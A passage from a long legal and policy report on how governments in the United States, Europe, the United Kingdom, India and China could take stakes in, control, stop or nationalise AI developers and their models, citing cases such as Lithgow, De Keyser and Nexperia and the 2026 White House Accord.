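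A weak legal basis matters little if nobody sues. Companies that have just taken the government's money have no reason to, but Press thinks a competitor might. A company that lost a missile contract to L3Harris could argue that the Pentagon had a financial interest in the winner. An AI developer that lost a Pentagon contract to a partly government-owned rival could try the same argument. The Senate's defence bill for 2027 would let one Pentagon office buy shares, within limits on the amounts and industries.

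### OpenAI's offer of 5%

In June 2026 Trump said he would meet "12 or 15 executives" from the AI industry to discuss "giving back something to the public", possibly as shares. On 2 July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had proposed giving the government 5% of the company to ease political pressure. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026) values the stake at about $42.6 billion, based on OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion. By late September OpenAI was reportedly seeking new money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, which would make the stake worth about $70 billion.

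An ordinary 5% stake would give the government little say over OpenAI's models because, under the structure OpenAI adopted in October 2025, its non-profit foundation appoints the directors. The government would have gained mainly money, and OpenAI goodwill. Techdirt describes the arrangement as Trump demanding a cut in return for not attacking the companies.

The offer does not appear to have led to a transfer of shares. Klaassen describes the government's holdings in November as ranging from chips and critical minerals to quantum computers and nuclear energy, and does not mention AI developers. OpenAI did sign an agreement with Trump that autumn, but it was about safety.

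### The White House Accord

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI. The one-page document provides for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The companies also promised internal controls to stop their models from hacking other systems. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, were at the White House lunch where executives agreed on the text, but neither company signed.

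All of the commitments are voluntary. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it sets no consequences for a company that ignores it, as The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) points out. It originally had no deadlines either. The companies agreed to some on 3 December, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

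- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls.
- By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance.

Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline. The companies themselves hire the auditors. None of these commitments gives the government a copy of a model or a veto over its release.

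The officials who oversee the Accord can pressure the companies in other ways. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs the task force that agreed the dates. One of his deputies on the task force, Emil Michael, wrote the Pentagon's memo against Anthropic and has threatened uncooperative AI companies with export controls. In October the task force told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. But Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026) reports that the task force is also meant to protect the industry from too many rules.

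The industry also wrote much of the Accord. According to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026), Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had the idea after talking to the Speaker of the House at a state dinner, and then circulated a draft. Nvidia's Jensen Huang gathered support from other executives, and administration officials helped with the text. The companies were therefore negotiating over an undemanding document that one of them had proposed, rather than facing an ultimatum like the one Hegseth gave Anthropic.

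### Who could stop a model under the bills in Congress

The Accord mentions possible future "laws or regulations". Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump still opposes legislation and Congress is at an impasse. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026) reports that Anthropic circulated a fourth proposal privately until Politico published it on 16 October.

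| Proposal | How the government could stop a model | When a court would normally be involved |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | By blocking a dangerous model, though the bill sets no binding federal safety standards | Afterwards, if the developer sues |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | By refusing the approval an advanced model would need before release | Afterwards, if the developer sues |
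| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | By blocking a dangerous model; it could also require limits on how fast capabilities grow | Afterwards, if the developer sues |
| Anthropic's bill | By showing a court that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk | Before the government can block the model |

The last column assumes that the first three proposals would follow the usual federal rule, under which a company challenges an agency's decision after the agency has made it.

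The main difference is who loses from a delay. Under Anthropic's bill, the model would stay available while the government gathered evidence and persuaded a judge. Under the MONITOR Act, a new model would stay off the market until officials approved it, and a developer could lose most of its lead in a few months' wait. Officials with that power could get many concessions without refusing any applications. The FRONTIER Act would also leave officials considerable discretion, because there would be no binding federal standard that a developer could show it had met.

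Safety advocates called Anthropic's bill weaker than the main bill already before Congress. A court could find it hard to call a danger "imminent" if the model only made an attack somewhat easier to plan. The bill might also protect developers less than it seems to. The Commerce Department, probably using export controls, got Fable 5 and Mythos 5 withdrawn within hours without going to a judge. Unless Congress restricted that power too, officials who couldn't prove that a catastrophe was imminent could use it again.

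### Voters, investors and donors

Elections have put pressure on the government to act on AI. The News International reports that the companies signed the Accord as voters' concerns were growing before the November midterms. An October AP-NORC poll found that most adults think AI is developing too fast. In a Pew Research Center survey published in April 2025, 58% of American adults worried more that the government would do too little to regulate AI than too much. These results don't show whether voters would accept a seizure, but a president who demanded more control over AI companies would not obviously be defying public opinion.

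Voters who dislike government shareholdings also have no obvious party to support, because Trump made the Intel deal and Sanders quickly backed it. Local opposition to data centres has had limited influence on the president. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that he supported their rapid expansion despite residents' concerns, while promising that tech companies would help the areas where they build.

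Investors have often welcomed the government as a shareholder. L3Harris's shares rose 11% when the Pentagon announced its investment, and Intel's rose about 5% on the day of its deal. The government paid roughly $20.50 each for Intel shares that were trading at nearly $25, so existing shareholders gave up some value, but they may have expected more federal help in return. Anthropic held the largest share offering on record eight weeks after a court upheld the Pentagon's designation, so its investors evidently did not think a fight with the government made the company worthless. They might react very differently to an attempted takeover, as jhallard expects.

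AI companies can also resist through campaign spending, but they do not all want the same thing. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict AI rules, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from donors including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. This spending is mostly about regulation, and it did not stop the administration from asking for shares. Techdirt complains that investors who attacked Biden's voluntary AI agreements have said little about Trump's much bigger demands. One of those investors, Marc Andreessen, joined a Pentagon policy board in June.

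### Consent given under threat

The main objection to these agreements is that they let the government avoid court challenges and the duty to pay. If Congress passed a law taking 5% of OpenAI, the owners could challenge it in court and claim the shares' market value. When OpenAI offers the same shares, the government owes only what it has agreed to pay, which may be nothing. Harrell accepts that some companies may be agreeing "under duress", but their agreement still counts legally.

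A company would find it hard to cancel such a deal. Contract law lets a party escape an agreement made under duress, but courts seldom apply this when the threat was to use a lawful power, such as refusing a licence. The company may have better protection if it refuses at the start. In *Koontz v St Johns River Water Management District* (2013), the Supreme Court held that officials may not make a building permit depend on a payment unrelated to the project's effects, even if the owner refuses and never gets the permit. That rule is about land, so an AI developer would have to persuade a court to extend it, probably while its model stayed off the market.

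Defenders of the deals can reply that companies get something valuable in return. Intel received its grant money sooner and no longer had to meet most of the conditions attached to it. MP Materials got a guaranteed minimum price for some of its products. The companies that signed the Accord have avoided binding rules, at least for now, and benefit from a US president who wants more data centres.

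Whether these gains make the consent genuine depends on what each company would have done without the threat. Harrell believes that most chipmakers would have refused federal grants in 2022 if they had to give up shares in return, so Intel's agreement three years later partly reflects how much weaker it had become. OpenAI reportedly made its offer because of political pressure. The argument that companies were coerced is weakest for the Accord, since Zuckerberg proposed it and Microsoft and Amazon felt able to stay out.

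Even a deal that benefits both sides can harm people who had no part in it. Intel's other shareholders now own a smaller share of the company, and taxpayers received stock in place of a firm promise of new factories. Harrell expects someone to sue eventually if the government regularly demands shares in return for contracts or licences. The most likely challengers are a company that refused the demand, a competitor or a shareholder whose stake has shrunk. All of them would face procedural obstacles before a judge considered whether the deal was legal.

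## Europe and the United Kingdom

A European government that nationalised an AI developer might lawfully pay its owners less than the developer was worth. The European Convention on Human Rights, which binds 46 countries including Britain, sets a looser standard for payment than the American rule of just compensation. But European judges also ask whether the government struck a fair balance between the public's interests and the owners', which American judges rarely do once the government has paid.

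### Lawfulness, public interest and fair balance

Article 1 of the first protocol to the European Convention on Human Rights protects the "peaceful enjoyment" of possessions, for companies as well as people. The European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 1 of Protocol No. 1* (2025) explains that possessions include more than physical goods, and that whether something counts as a possession does not depend on how national law classifies it. Model weights might therefore qualify even in a country where it is unclear whether copyright covers them.

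The European Court of Human Rights distinguishes between depriving an owner of property and controlling how the owner uses it. A state must normally compensate the owner for a deprivation, but often not for a control. Cancelling a business licence or freezing a bank account counts as control, and a stop order against a model probably would too. But the court looks at what the state did in practice. When the Greek navy built a base on private land and kept the owners out, the court treated this as expropriation although Greece had never formally taken the land. It would probably reach the same conclusion if a government ran a developer's servers indefinitely, even without taking the developer's shares.

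Any interference with property needs a legal basis clear enough for owners to foresee how officials might use it, and owners must get a reasonable chance to challenge the decision. In 2020 the Strasbourg court ruled against Latvia because a criminal court had confiscated everything a man owned without specifying the property. In an earlier Italian case, a town unlawfully occupied a company's land to build a road and a judge approved the occupation afterwards, but the Strasbourg court did not accept that approval. A government that seized a data centre first and looked for a legal basis later would have the same problem.

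The state must also act in the public interest, which is easy to show. The court has accepted aims as different as nationalising an industry, regulating energy and preventing tax evasion, and national defence would plainly qualify.

Most disputes are about the fair balance. Bulgarian police kept a man's server for about seven and a half months while they investigated other people. The court found in 2020 that this was unfair to him, partly because the police could have copied the data and returned the server. An American judge had made the same point in the Steve Jackson Games case. Copying would not help a developer that wanted to keep its weights secret, however.

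Article 17 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights also protects property. It binds EU institutions, and member states when they apply EU law. Schabas (2015), in *Article 1. Protection of property*, notes that it is meant to have the same meaning and scope as the Convention's article, although it is more explicit about compensation. It requires "fair compensation being paid in good time" and adds that intellectual property "shall be protected". The EU treaties let each country decide which industries the state should own, so EU law does not in itself forbid nationalising an AI company.

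### Shipyards at 1974 prices

Britain tested how little a state can pay for the companies it takes when it nationalised its aircraft and shipbuilding industries in 1977. Parliament set the price of 31 companies at the average value of their shares in the six months to 28 February 1974, the day of the election that brought Labour to power. The state took the companies more than three years later, after high inflation. Almost none of them were listed on the stock market, so the government and the owners had to estimate what investors would have paid in 1974. The owners received government stock rather than cash, and no premium for giving up control, although they said takeover bidders in early 1977 were paying an average of 34% above the market price.

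The Conservatives, who returned to power in 1979, called the terms "grossly unfair to some of the companies" but left them in place because many people had since sold shares on the basis of them. Sir William Lithgow and several companies then took their case to Strasbourg.

In *Lithgow and Others v. the United Kingdom* (1986), the European Court of Human Rights found no violation. It held that compensation must normally be reasonably related to the property's value, but that a state pursuing economic reform or social justice may pay less than the full market price. The court would accept Parliament's choice unless it was "manifestly without reasonable foundation". A government nationalising a whole industry needs one formula, fixed in advance, and an early valuation date keeps the threat of nationalisation from distorting the price. The state had also accepted the risk that some companies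 would lose value before it took them.

In a House of Lords debate that November, a critic of the ruling pointed out that five of the 18 judges had found a violation (Hansard 1986). He added that three of the companies had received less than the cash in their accounts.

The choice of valuation date could matter more for AI than it did for shipyards. Suppose a country nationalised its AI industry at average prices from three years earlier, and one developer's value had risen from €10 billion to €40 billion by the day of the takeover. An American court would start from €40 billion. The European government could cite *Lithgow* for paying €10 billion, while the owners would reply that a quarter of the company's value is not reasonably related to its full value. The owners would have a better case if the state had singled out their company, since the European Court of Human Rights relied heavily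 in *Lithgow* on the need for a common formula. Foreign shareholders could also invoke the international rules on compensation, which the court held do not protect a state's own nationals, and perhaps an investment treaty.

### Socialisation in Germany, requisition in France

National constitutions can restrict expropriation more than the European Convention on Human Rights does, or can encourage it. Article 14 of Germany's Basic Law allows expropriation only for the public good and under a law that sets the compensation. The amount must balance the interests of the public and the owner, so it can be below the market price. The owner can dispute it in court.

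Article 15 of Germany's Basic Law lets parliament transfer land, natural resources and "means of production" to public ownership, with compensation, for the purpose of socialisation, which means running part of the economy for the common good. The government would therefore not need a particular project, such as a road, to justify the transfer. A data centre could well be a means of production, though lawyers disagree about whether the phrase covers service businesses.

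No German government has used Article 15 of the constitution, which allows private property such as land and means of production to be taken into public ownership. In a 2021 referendum, nearly three in five Berlin voters supported using it against landlords with more than 3,000 flats. A commission appointed by the city concluded in 2023 that this would be lawful and that the landlords could receive less than market value. Germany's Constitutional Court has not ruled on the question, so a government that used the article against an AI company would take a considerable legal risk.

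France could act more quickly. Under a defence law of August 2023, the Council of Ministers can requisition people, goods and services by decree if there is a present or foreseeable threat to activities essential to the life of the nation, to the population or to the country's territory. The threat does not have to be a war. The power plainly covers servers, which are goods. Its reach over people is more unusual, because it could oblige engineers to keep a model running, whereas staff at a seized American company could resign.

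French requisition law has traditionally compensated owners for direct losses but not for lost profits. Outright nationalisation costs the state more, because the French constitution requires "just and prior" compensation. In January 1982 the Constitutional Council blocked President Mitterrand's nationalisation of banks and industrial companies because the compensation was too low, and the government had to improve its offer. French owners can therefore receive more under their own constitution than *Lithgow* would guarantee them.

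### De Keyser's hotel and Burmah's oil

Britain has no constitution that overrides Parliament, and its courts protect owners mainly by limiting what ministers may do without a statute. In May 1916 the War Office wanted De Keyser's Royal Hotel in London for Royal Flying Corps staff. It could not agree a rent with the owners, so it took the building and denied that they had a legal right to payment. Government lawyers relied partly on the royal prerogative, the powers the Crown holds without an Act of Parliament.

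The House of Lords ruled against the government in *Attorney-General v De Keyser's Royal Hotel, Limited* (1920). The Spectator (1920) reported the judges' finding that earlier governments had not used the prerogative to take property without paying. The judges also held that Parliament had replaced the prerogative in such cases with the Defence Acts, which provided for compensation. Ministers could not avoid a statute's conditions by claiming an older power that had none. The US Supreme Court reasoned similarly when it stopped President Truman from keeping control of the steel mills. British judges also presume that a statute allowing the government to take property requires payment unless its words clearly rule this out.

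The prerogative still covered some wartime acts. In 1942 British forces destroyed oil installations near Rangoon the day before Japanese troops occupied the city. In *Burmah Oil Company (Burma Trading) Limited v Lord Advocate*, decided in April 1964, the House of Lords held by three to two that the Crown had to pay for this deliberate destruction, though it would have owed nothing for damage in battle. The US Supreme Court had earlier denied compensation for the oil terminals in Manila.

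Burmah Oil never received the compensation. The *War Damage Act 1965* abolished the right to payment for property the Crown lawfully damages or destroys during a war or "in contemplation of the outbreak of" one. It applied to past as well as future acts. The Act also required courts to dismiss claims already before them (Dickson, *Robert Dickson reveals how retrospective legislation arose from the Burma conflict*). In the parliamentary debate, the Lord Chancellor accepted that retrospective laws are generally wrong and contrary to the rule of law, but argued that this case deserved an exception (Hansard, *War Damage Bill*).

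The 1965 Act is still in force, so if the army wiped a British data centre to keep an invader from capturing model weights, the owner would have no common-law claim. The Act does not cover property the Crown takes and uses, so an owner whose servers the army requisitioned could still rely on *De Keyser*.

The UK might now find it harder to cancel an owner's compensation by retroactive law, as it did to Burmah Oil in 1965. In 1994 the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg ruled against Greece for passing a law that cancelled an arbitration award the state had lost. Under the Human Rights Act 1998, British judges can declare that an Act of Parliament breaches the European Convention on Human Rights, but they cannot strike it down. The owner of seized servers or models might therefore have to go to Strasbourg to get compensation.

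### The powers British ministers have now

The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 gives UK ministers their broadest power, which is to make emergency regulations to requisition, confiscate or destroy property "with or without compensation". An emergency means a threat of serious damage to human welfare or the environment, or war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to national security. An AI system disabling hospitals or the electricity supply would meet this test, but a developer's refusal to sign a defence contract would not.

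To make emergency regulations, UK ministers must show that the need is urgent and that existing laws might not be enough. The regulations lapse after seven days unless both Houses of Parliament approve them, and after 30 days in any case, though ministers can make new ones. Courts can quash regulations that breach the European Convention on Human Rights, including its rule on property. Ministers did not use these powers even in the Covid-19 pandemic, so nobody knows how closely judges would examine a claim that an AI emergency had begun.

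The National Security and Investment Act 2021 is narrower, but ministers do use it. They can review a deal in which someone gains control of a company or an asset, and can block it, attach conditions or order a sale. Assets include source code, algorithms and trade secrets, so a transfer of model weights could fall under the Act. Ministers cannot use the Act to take a company themselves, and cannot easily use it against a developer whose ownership has not changed.

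A forced sale can still cost an owner a lot of money. In January 2021 LetterOne, an investment group founded by Russian businessmen, bought a shell company for £100 and turned it into a broadband provider called Upp. A senior official had told the group that she "could not imagine" ministers intervening. After Russia invaded Ukraine, ministers ordered LetterOne to sell Upp. LetterOne had invested £143.7 million by the time Virgin Media O2 bought the company in September 2023. It complained that bidders had offered less because they knew it had to sell.

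In *L1T FM Holdings Limited v Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster* (2025), the Court of Appeal rejected LetterOne's claim for the difference between the sale price and the fair market value. LetterOne had sold in an open market, chosen its buyer and kept the proceeds, and the judges thought that arguments over a hypothetical fair price could delay the removal of a security risk. They also gave Parliament and ministers wide discretion, since Parliament could have included a compensation scheme in the Act but had not.

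The judges considered an earlier case about Northern Rock, a bank that Britain nationalised in 2008. Lord Justice Laws had said in that case that owners should get something close to market value when the state takes one property for a limited purpose, but may get less when the aim is a broad matter of "high politics". Parliament had told the bank's valuer to ignore the public support that was keeping it in business, and he valued the shares at nothing. A British government that had rescued an AI company could use the same method to take it over cheaply, as Ackerman wants.

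LetterOne has appealed to the UK Supreme Court, which heard *L1T FM Holdings UK Limited v Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster* (2026) on 10 November. The issue is whether the state can pay less than market value when full payment would not undermine its aim. If LetterOne wins, ministers who force the sale of an AI company might have to pay its owner the amount by which the forced sale lowered the price.

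Other owners' challenges have also failed so far. HSF Kramer's *Procedural flaw under the National Security and Investment Act regime* describes a 2025 case in which judges accepted that the government had made a procedural mistake and still upheld its order to sell.

Ministers have also sought more direct control over data centres. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, would regulate data centres with a capacity of at least one megawatt, or at least ten if a company runs the site only for itself. As introduced, it would let ministers direct a regulated company to act against a threat to national security, for example by isolating a risky system. The maximum fine for disobeying would be £17 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Such a direction would be a stop order and would fill the kind of gap the Brown University paper found in American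 law.

### The Dutch intervention at Nexperia

The nearest European test of an emergency takeover in the technology industry involved Nexperia, a company based in Nijmegen that makes cheap, ordinary chips that carmakers use in huge numbers. The United States had put its Chinese owner, Wingtech, on a trade blacklist in December 2024. On 30 September 2025 the US government extended the blacklist's restrictions to companies at least half owned by a blacklisted firm (Baker McKenzie, *Dutch government uses rare emergency powers to intervene in Chinese-owned Nexperia*, 2025). The same day, the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, issued an order against Nexperia.

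Karremans used the Goods Availability Act of 1952, which no minister had used before. According to Evertiq's *Netherlands lifts control of Nexperia after talks with China* (2025), officials suspected that the chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, was trying to move assets, technology and knowledge abroad. The state took no shares in Nexperia, but the order let Karremans block or reverse decisions that could harm the company, its future as a European business or Europe's supply of chips. The Government of the Netherlands stressed in *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025) that ordinary production could continue. Nexperia could challenge the order in court, but the order would apply in the meantime.

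A court took more control than the minister did. Some of Nexperia's directors had asked the Enterprise Chamber in Amsterdam, which handles disputes inside companies, to intervene. They alleged, among other things, that Zhang had made Nexperia order far more silicon wafers than it needed from another of his businesses. In early October the judges ruled that there were well-founded reasons to doubt how he was running the company. They suspended him and transferred the voting rights on 99 of Nexperia's 100 shares to an independent holder, according to All About Industries' *Netherlands orders oversight of Nexperia*. The remaining share let the Chinese owner attend meetings and see shareholder information.

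The Dutch government said that the directors had started this case themselves and that it had no part in Zhang's suspension. The court also said, in an explanation published on Rechtspraak, the Dutch judiciary's website, that the minister's order played no role in its ruling. Many people in China doubted this because of the timing. Court papers also showed that American officials had told the Dutch in June that Zhang would probably have to go for Nexperia to escape the US restrictions.

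China soon banned exports from Nexperia's Chinese sites. Most of the chips Nexperia makes in Europe go to a factory in Dongguan, in southern China, for testing and packaging, so the ban kept many from reaching customers. Carmakers warned of shutdowns, and Honda stopped production at a plant in Mexico. Nexperia's Chinese unit told its employees not to follow instructions from the head office in Nijmegen, and the Dutch side stopped sending it wafers. Dutch law could determine who ran the head office but had little effect on the Dongguan factory.

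Karremans suspended his order on 19 November, 50 days after issuing it, following talks with China. Taylor Wessing (2025) suggests that pressure from the car industry may have influenced him. Nexperia still had to tell the ministry about transfers of knowledge and equipment between its sites, according to Loyens & Loeff's *Government intervention*.

The court's measures stayed in force because they came from a separate case under company law. On 11 February 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered a full investigation and kept Zhang suspended, as Dutch News' *Court orders investigation into chipmaker Nexperia* (2026) reported. The two halves of the business then sued each other. In May Wingtech announced a claim of about €1 billion in a Chinese court, according to EconoTimes' *Nexperia Says It Seeks Damages From Wingtech, Founder in Dutch Court* (2026). In November Nexperia filed a $2 billion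 suit in the Netherlands against Wingtech, Zhang and its own Chinese units, and won an injunction protecting its intellectual property in the EU, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026). Nexperia accuses them of building a rival supply chain in China, and Wingtech rejects the claim.

On 11 November the Enterprise Chamber forbade Wingtech to interfere in Nexperia's daily business and ordered it to withdraw some of its claims in China, with penalties of up to €300 million for disobeying. Wingtech said that it would appeal and that the ruling has no legal effect in China, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026). Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports that the court-appointed officials are asking investors whether they would buy a majority or minority stake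 in Nexperia. Wingtech says the officials have proposed splitting off the Chinese operations, but they deny planning to divide the company.

A European government that took control of an AI developer, as the Dutch government did with Nexperia, would probably have less leverage over the company's foreign operations. Nexperia's Chinese factory needed wafers from Europe, but a foreign owner with a copy of the weights could run the model without the seized office. European developers also depend on American-designed chips and often on American cloud companies, so the US government could retaliate against a seizure as effectively as China did. A minister who relied on the Dutch Goods Availability Act of 1952 would first have to persuade a court that a model counts as "goods".

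Going through the Enterprise Chamber avoids that last problem, because its powers apply to companies whatever they make. But it can act only if directors or others entitled to bring a case do so and show reasons to doubt the company's management. If a well-run developer refused to work for the army, the judges would have little reason to intervene.

### What the European Commission can do to a model

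The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission regulate AI models, though the Commission could not take over the companies that own them. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models, such as Claude or GPT. It can demand documents from a developer and evaluate a model, either itself or through independent experts. For an evaluation, it can request access to the model through the developer's online interface or by other technical means, including the source code.

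If the Commission finds that the developer is breaking the rules or that the model poses a serious risk across the EU, it can ask the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Act calls these "requests", but the Commission can fine a developer that ignores one up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The developer can challenge the fine before the EU's courts, which can cancel, reduce or increase it.

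None of this amounts to seizure. A developer that withdrew its model from Europe would keep the weights and servers and could keep selling the model in America or Asia. The Commission would gain no right to run the model or give it to a European competitor. Under the Convention, a withdrawal looks like a control on the use of property, so the EU would normally owe no compensation, although its decision would have to be proportionate. Withdrawal could still severely harm a European developer with few customers elsewhere.

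An evaluation comes closer to a taking, because officials might see code and other secrets the developer has shown to no one else. But the Act requires them to keep this information confidential and gives them access only to check for compliance and risk. The Act also excludes AI used solely for military, defence or national security purposes, so a European government that wanted a model for its army would have to negotiate for it or rely on national law.

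## India, China and the Gulf states

In India, China, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), a local company whose servers the state takes depends on its own country's judges. A foreign company may also be able to use an investment treaty. None of the four countries has an equivalent of the European Court of Human Rights, to which an owner who loses in a European country's courts can usually still apply.

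The constitutional texts of all four countries protect private property in similar words. The countries differ more in who must approve a taking and who can reverse it.

| | Law that permits a taking | Who must approve it | What the owner should receive | Who can overturn it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | A specific statute, which Article 300A of the constitution requires | The legislature; for telecom networks, the government or an authorised officer | Normally fair compensation, which can be below market value | The High Courts and the Supreme Court, which can strike down the statute |
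| China | Article 13 of the constitution, with laws on mobilisation, emergencies and intelligence | The national legislature's standing committee for mobilisation; officials for most other powers | Compensation, which for a requisition mainly covers direct losses | Courts can cancel some official decisions but not laws or acts of national defence |
| Saudi Arabia | Article 18 of the Basic Law, with royal decrees | The king or his ministers | Fair compensation | The Board of Grievances, an administrative court, except for "acts of sovereignty" |
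| UAE | Article 21 of the constitution, with federal or emirate laws | The rulers and their ministers | Just compensation | The courts, including a Federal Supreme Court that can review laws |

### India's banks and Mumbai's landlords

In July 1969 Indira Gandhi's government nationalised 14 of India's largest private banks. The Supreme Court struck down the law the following February, partly because its compensation formula ignored some of the banks' assets. Parliament passed a new law that named a sum for each bank, then amended the constitution to stop judges from questioning such sums. In 1978 it removed the right to property from the list of fundamental rights. Owners now rely on Article 300A, under which nobody may lose property "save by authority of law".

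Under Article 300A of India's constitution, a minister cannot take a data centre without a statute, although the government can issue a temporary one when Parliament is not sitting, as it did in 1969. The article does not mention payment, but in May 2024 two Supreme Court judges interpreted it as including rights to notice, a hearing, reasons and fair compensation. An owner can sue in a High Court but can't go straight to the Supreme Court on a property claim alone, because that route is reserved for fundamental rights.

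Six months later, nine judges decided how far a legislature can go in redistributing private property. Landlords in Mumbai had challenged a state law that let a housing authority take over run-down buildings for 100 times the monthly rent if 70% of the occupants asked. The state relied on Article 31C of the constitution, which protects laws that distribute the "material resources of the community" for the common good from the objection that they treat owners unequally or restrict their freedom to do business. If all private property were such a resource, legislatures could use Article 31C to protect almost any taking.

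The Supreme Court of India rejected that reading in *Property Owners Association & Ors. v. State of Maharashtra & Ors* (2024). Supreme Court Observer's *Nature of private property* counts the vote as eight to one. Some private property can still qualify, but judges must consider the nature of the resource, its effect on the community's well-being, its scarcity and the consequences of a few private owners controlling it. A cluster of 50,000 AI chips would meet this test far more easily than a block of flats. Model weights are harder to classify because they are scarce only while the developer keeps them secret, but the government could point out how few companies own powerful models.

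Under the ruling, Parliament could still nationalise an AI company that was not a material resource, because the judges held that the power to acquire property comes from elsewhere in the constitution, including eminent domain. Parliament would then have to defend the law against the claim that it unfairly singled out one company. Law and Other Things' *A Discussion on Property Owners Association v. State of Maharashtra* criticises the Court for not engaging with eminent domain, and the judgment does leave the limits of that power to other cases.

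In a public emergency or for public safety, India's central government, a state government or a specially authorised officer can already take temporary possession of a telecom service or network, according to Indian Kanoon's *Section 20(1) in The Telecommunications Act, 2023* (2023). They must consider this "necessary or expedient", but they do not need a judge's permission. The clause does not set compensation, so the owner would have to claim it under Article 300A.

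Whether the Indian government can use this power to seize AI servers depends on who runs them. India Code's *The Telecommunications Act, 2023* (2023) defines telecommunication to include messages that a computer processes on the way, and it treats software "integral" to telecom equipment as part of that equipment. But the state can take possession only from a company with a telecom authorisation. An AI developer that only rents servers would therefore have a good argument that the Act does not apply to it, while a phone company that runs AI models inside its own network would have a weaker one.

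Indian judges may be slow to intervene in an emergency. The government cut off the internet in Kashmir in August 2019. In January 2020 the Supreme Court held that the government must publish shutdown orders and review them regularly, but did not order it to restore the connection. High-speed mobile service did not return until February 2021.

### China's emergency laws

Since 2004, Article 13 of China's constitution has allowed the state to expropriate or requisition citizens' private property in the public interest, in accordance with law and with compensation. The Civil Code requires the compensation to be "fair and reasonable", and a 2019 law gives foreign investors similar protection. Chinese courts cannot strike down a statute for breaching the constitution, so these provisions mostly help owners who are disputing the amount of compensation.

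China's National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010 grants the broadest power. As passed, it applies once the standing committee of the National People's Congress, the national legislature, has decided to mobilise the country or part of it. The armed forces then state what they need, and local governments collect it from companies and individuals, who may not refuse. The law covers equipment and facilities used for production or services, which plainly includes servers, but exempts homes and household goods. Local governments must return what they took and compensate owners for direct losses.

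The Chinese state can use a company's equipment even without mobilisation. Under the National Intelligence Law of 2017, organisations must support intelligence work, and officers can requisition communications equipment and premises but must return them and compensate for any loss. The Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to give technical help to the police and state security agencies. The Data Security Law of 2021 obliges companies to hand over data for security or criminal investigations, after "strict" approval procedures inside the government. Because a model's weights are data, officials could probably demand a copy without seizing any servers.

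Owners can ask a Chinese court to review a requisition they consider unlawful or compensation they consider inadequate. But the Administrative Litigation Law excludes acts of state, such as those concerning national defence, from review, and the Communist Party has authority over the courts, so a developer that sued over a military requisition would have little chance of stopping it.

### One per cent of ByteDance

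Chinese officials seldom need these powers against a technology company because they have influence inside it. A company with at least three Communist Party members is supposed to have a Party organisation, and company law requires the company to support its activities. In a private company, the Party organisation does not usually vote on business decisions, though its secretary may be a senior manager.

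A small shareholding can give the state a formal vote on a company's board. In April 2021 a company owned by three state bodies, one of them a fund linked to the internet regulator, bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary. The stake let it appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors, and it chose Wu Shugang, who had worked in internet regulation. ByteDance, which owned TikTok and now also develops AI models, said the arrangement was necessary for Chinese news licences and did not affect its business abroad. One director of three can be outvoted, but he can learn the company's plans and tell it what officials want. The American government's single share in U.S. Steel also gives it far more influence than the size of the holding suggests.

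A company that ignores what Chinese officials want can lose its business quickly. The ride-hailing company DiDi raised $4.4 billion in New York on 30 June 2021, reportedly after China's internet regulator suggested a delay. Within days the regulator opened a security review and ordered app stores to remove DiDi's app. DiDi left the New York exchange the next year and paid a fine of about $1.2 billion. Its app returned in January 2023. The state applied this pressure without taking any of DiDi's servers or shares. An AI developer in the same position would find it very hard to refuse a request for its model weights.

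Formal takeovers still happen when a company is failing or its owner is in prison. In February 2018 Chinese regulators took control of Anbang, an insurer that had borrowed heavily to buy foreign hotels, and ran it for two years. Its chairman received an 18-year sentence for fraud and embezzlement.

This control also has drawbacks for the state. A campaign against internet companies, which began in late 2020 when regulators stopped the share sale of the payments company Ant, contributed to a fall of more than $1 trillion in the value of Chinese technology shares. Investment in start-ups fell too. By February 2025 Xi Jinping was meeting technology founders, including Ant's founder, Jack Ma, and Liang Wenfeng of the AI developer DeepSeek, to encourage them. A law to promote private business, which took effect that May, repeats the promise of fair compensation for expropriated property.

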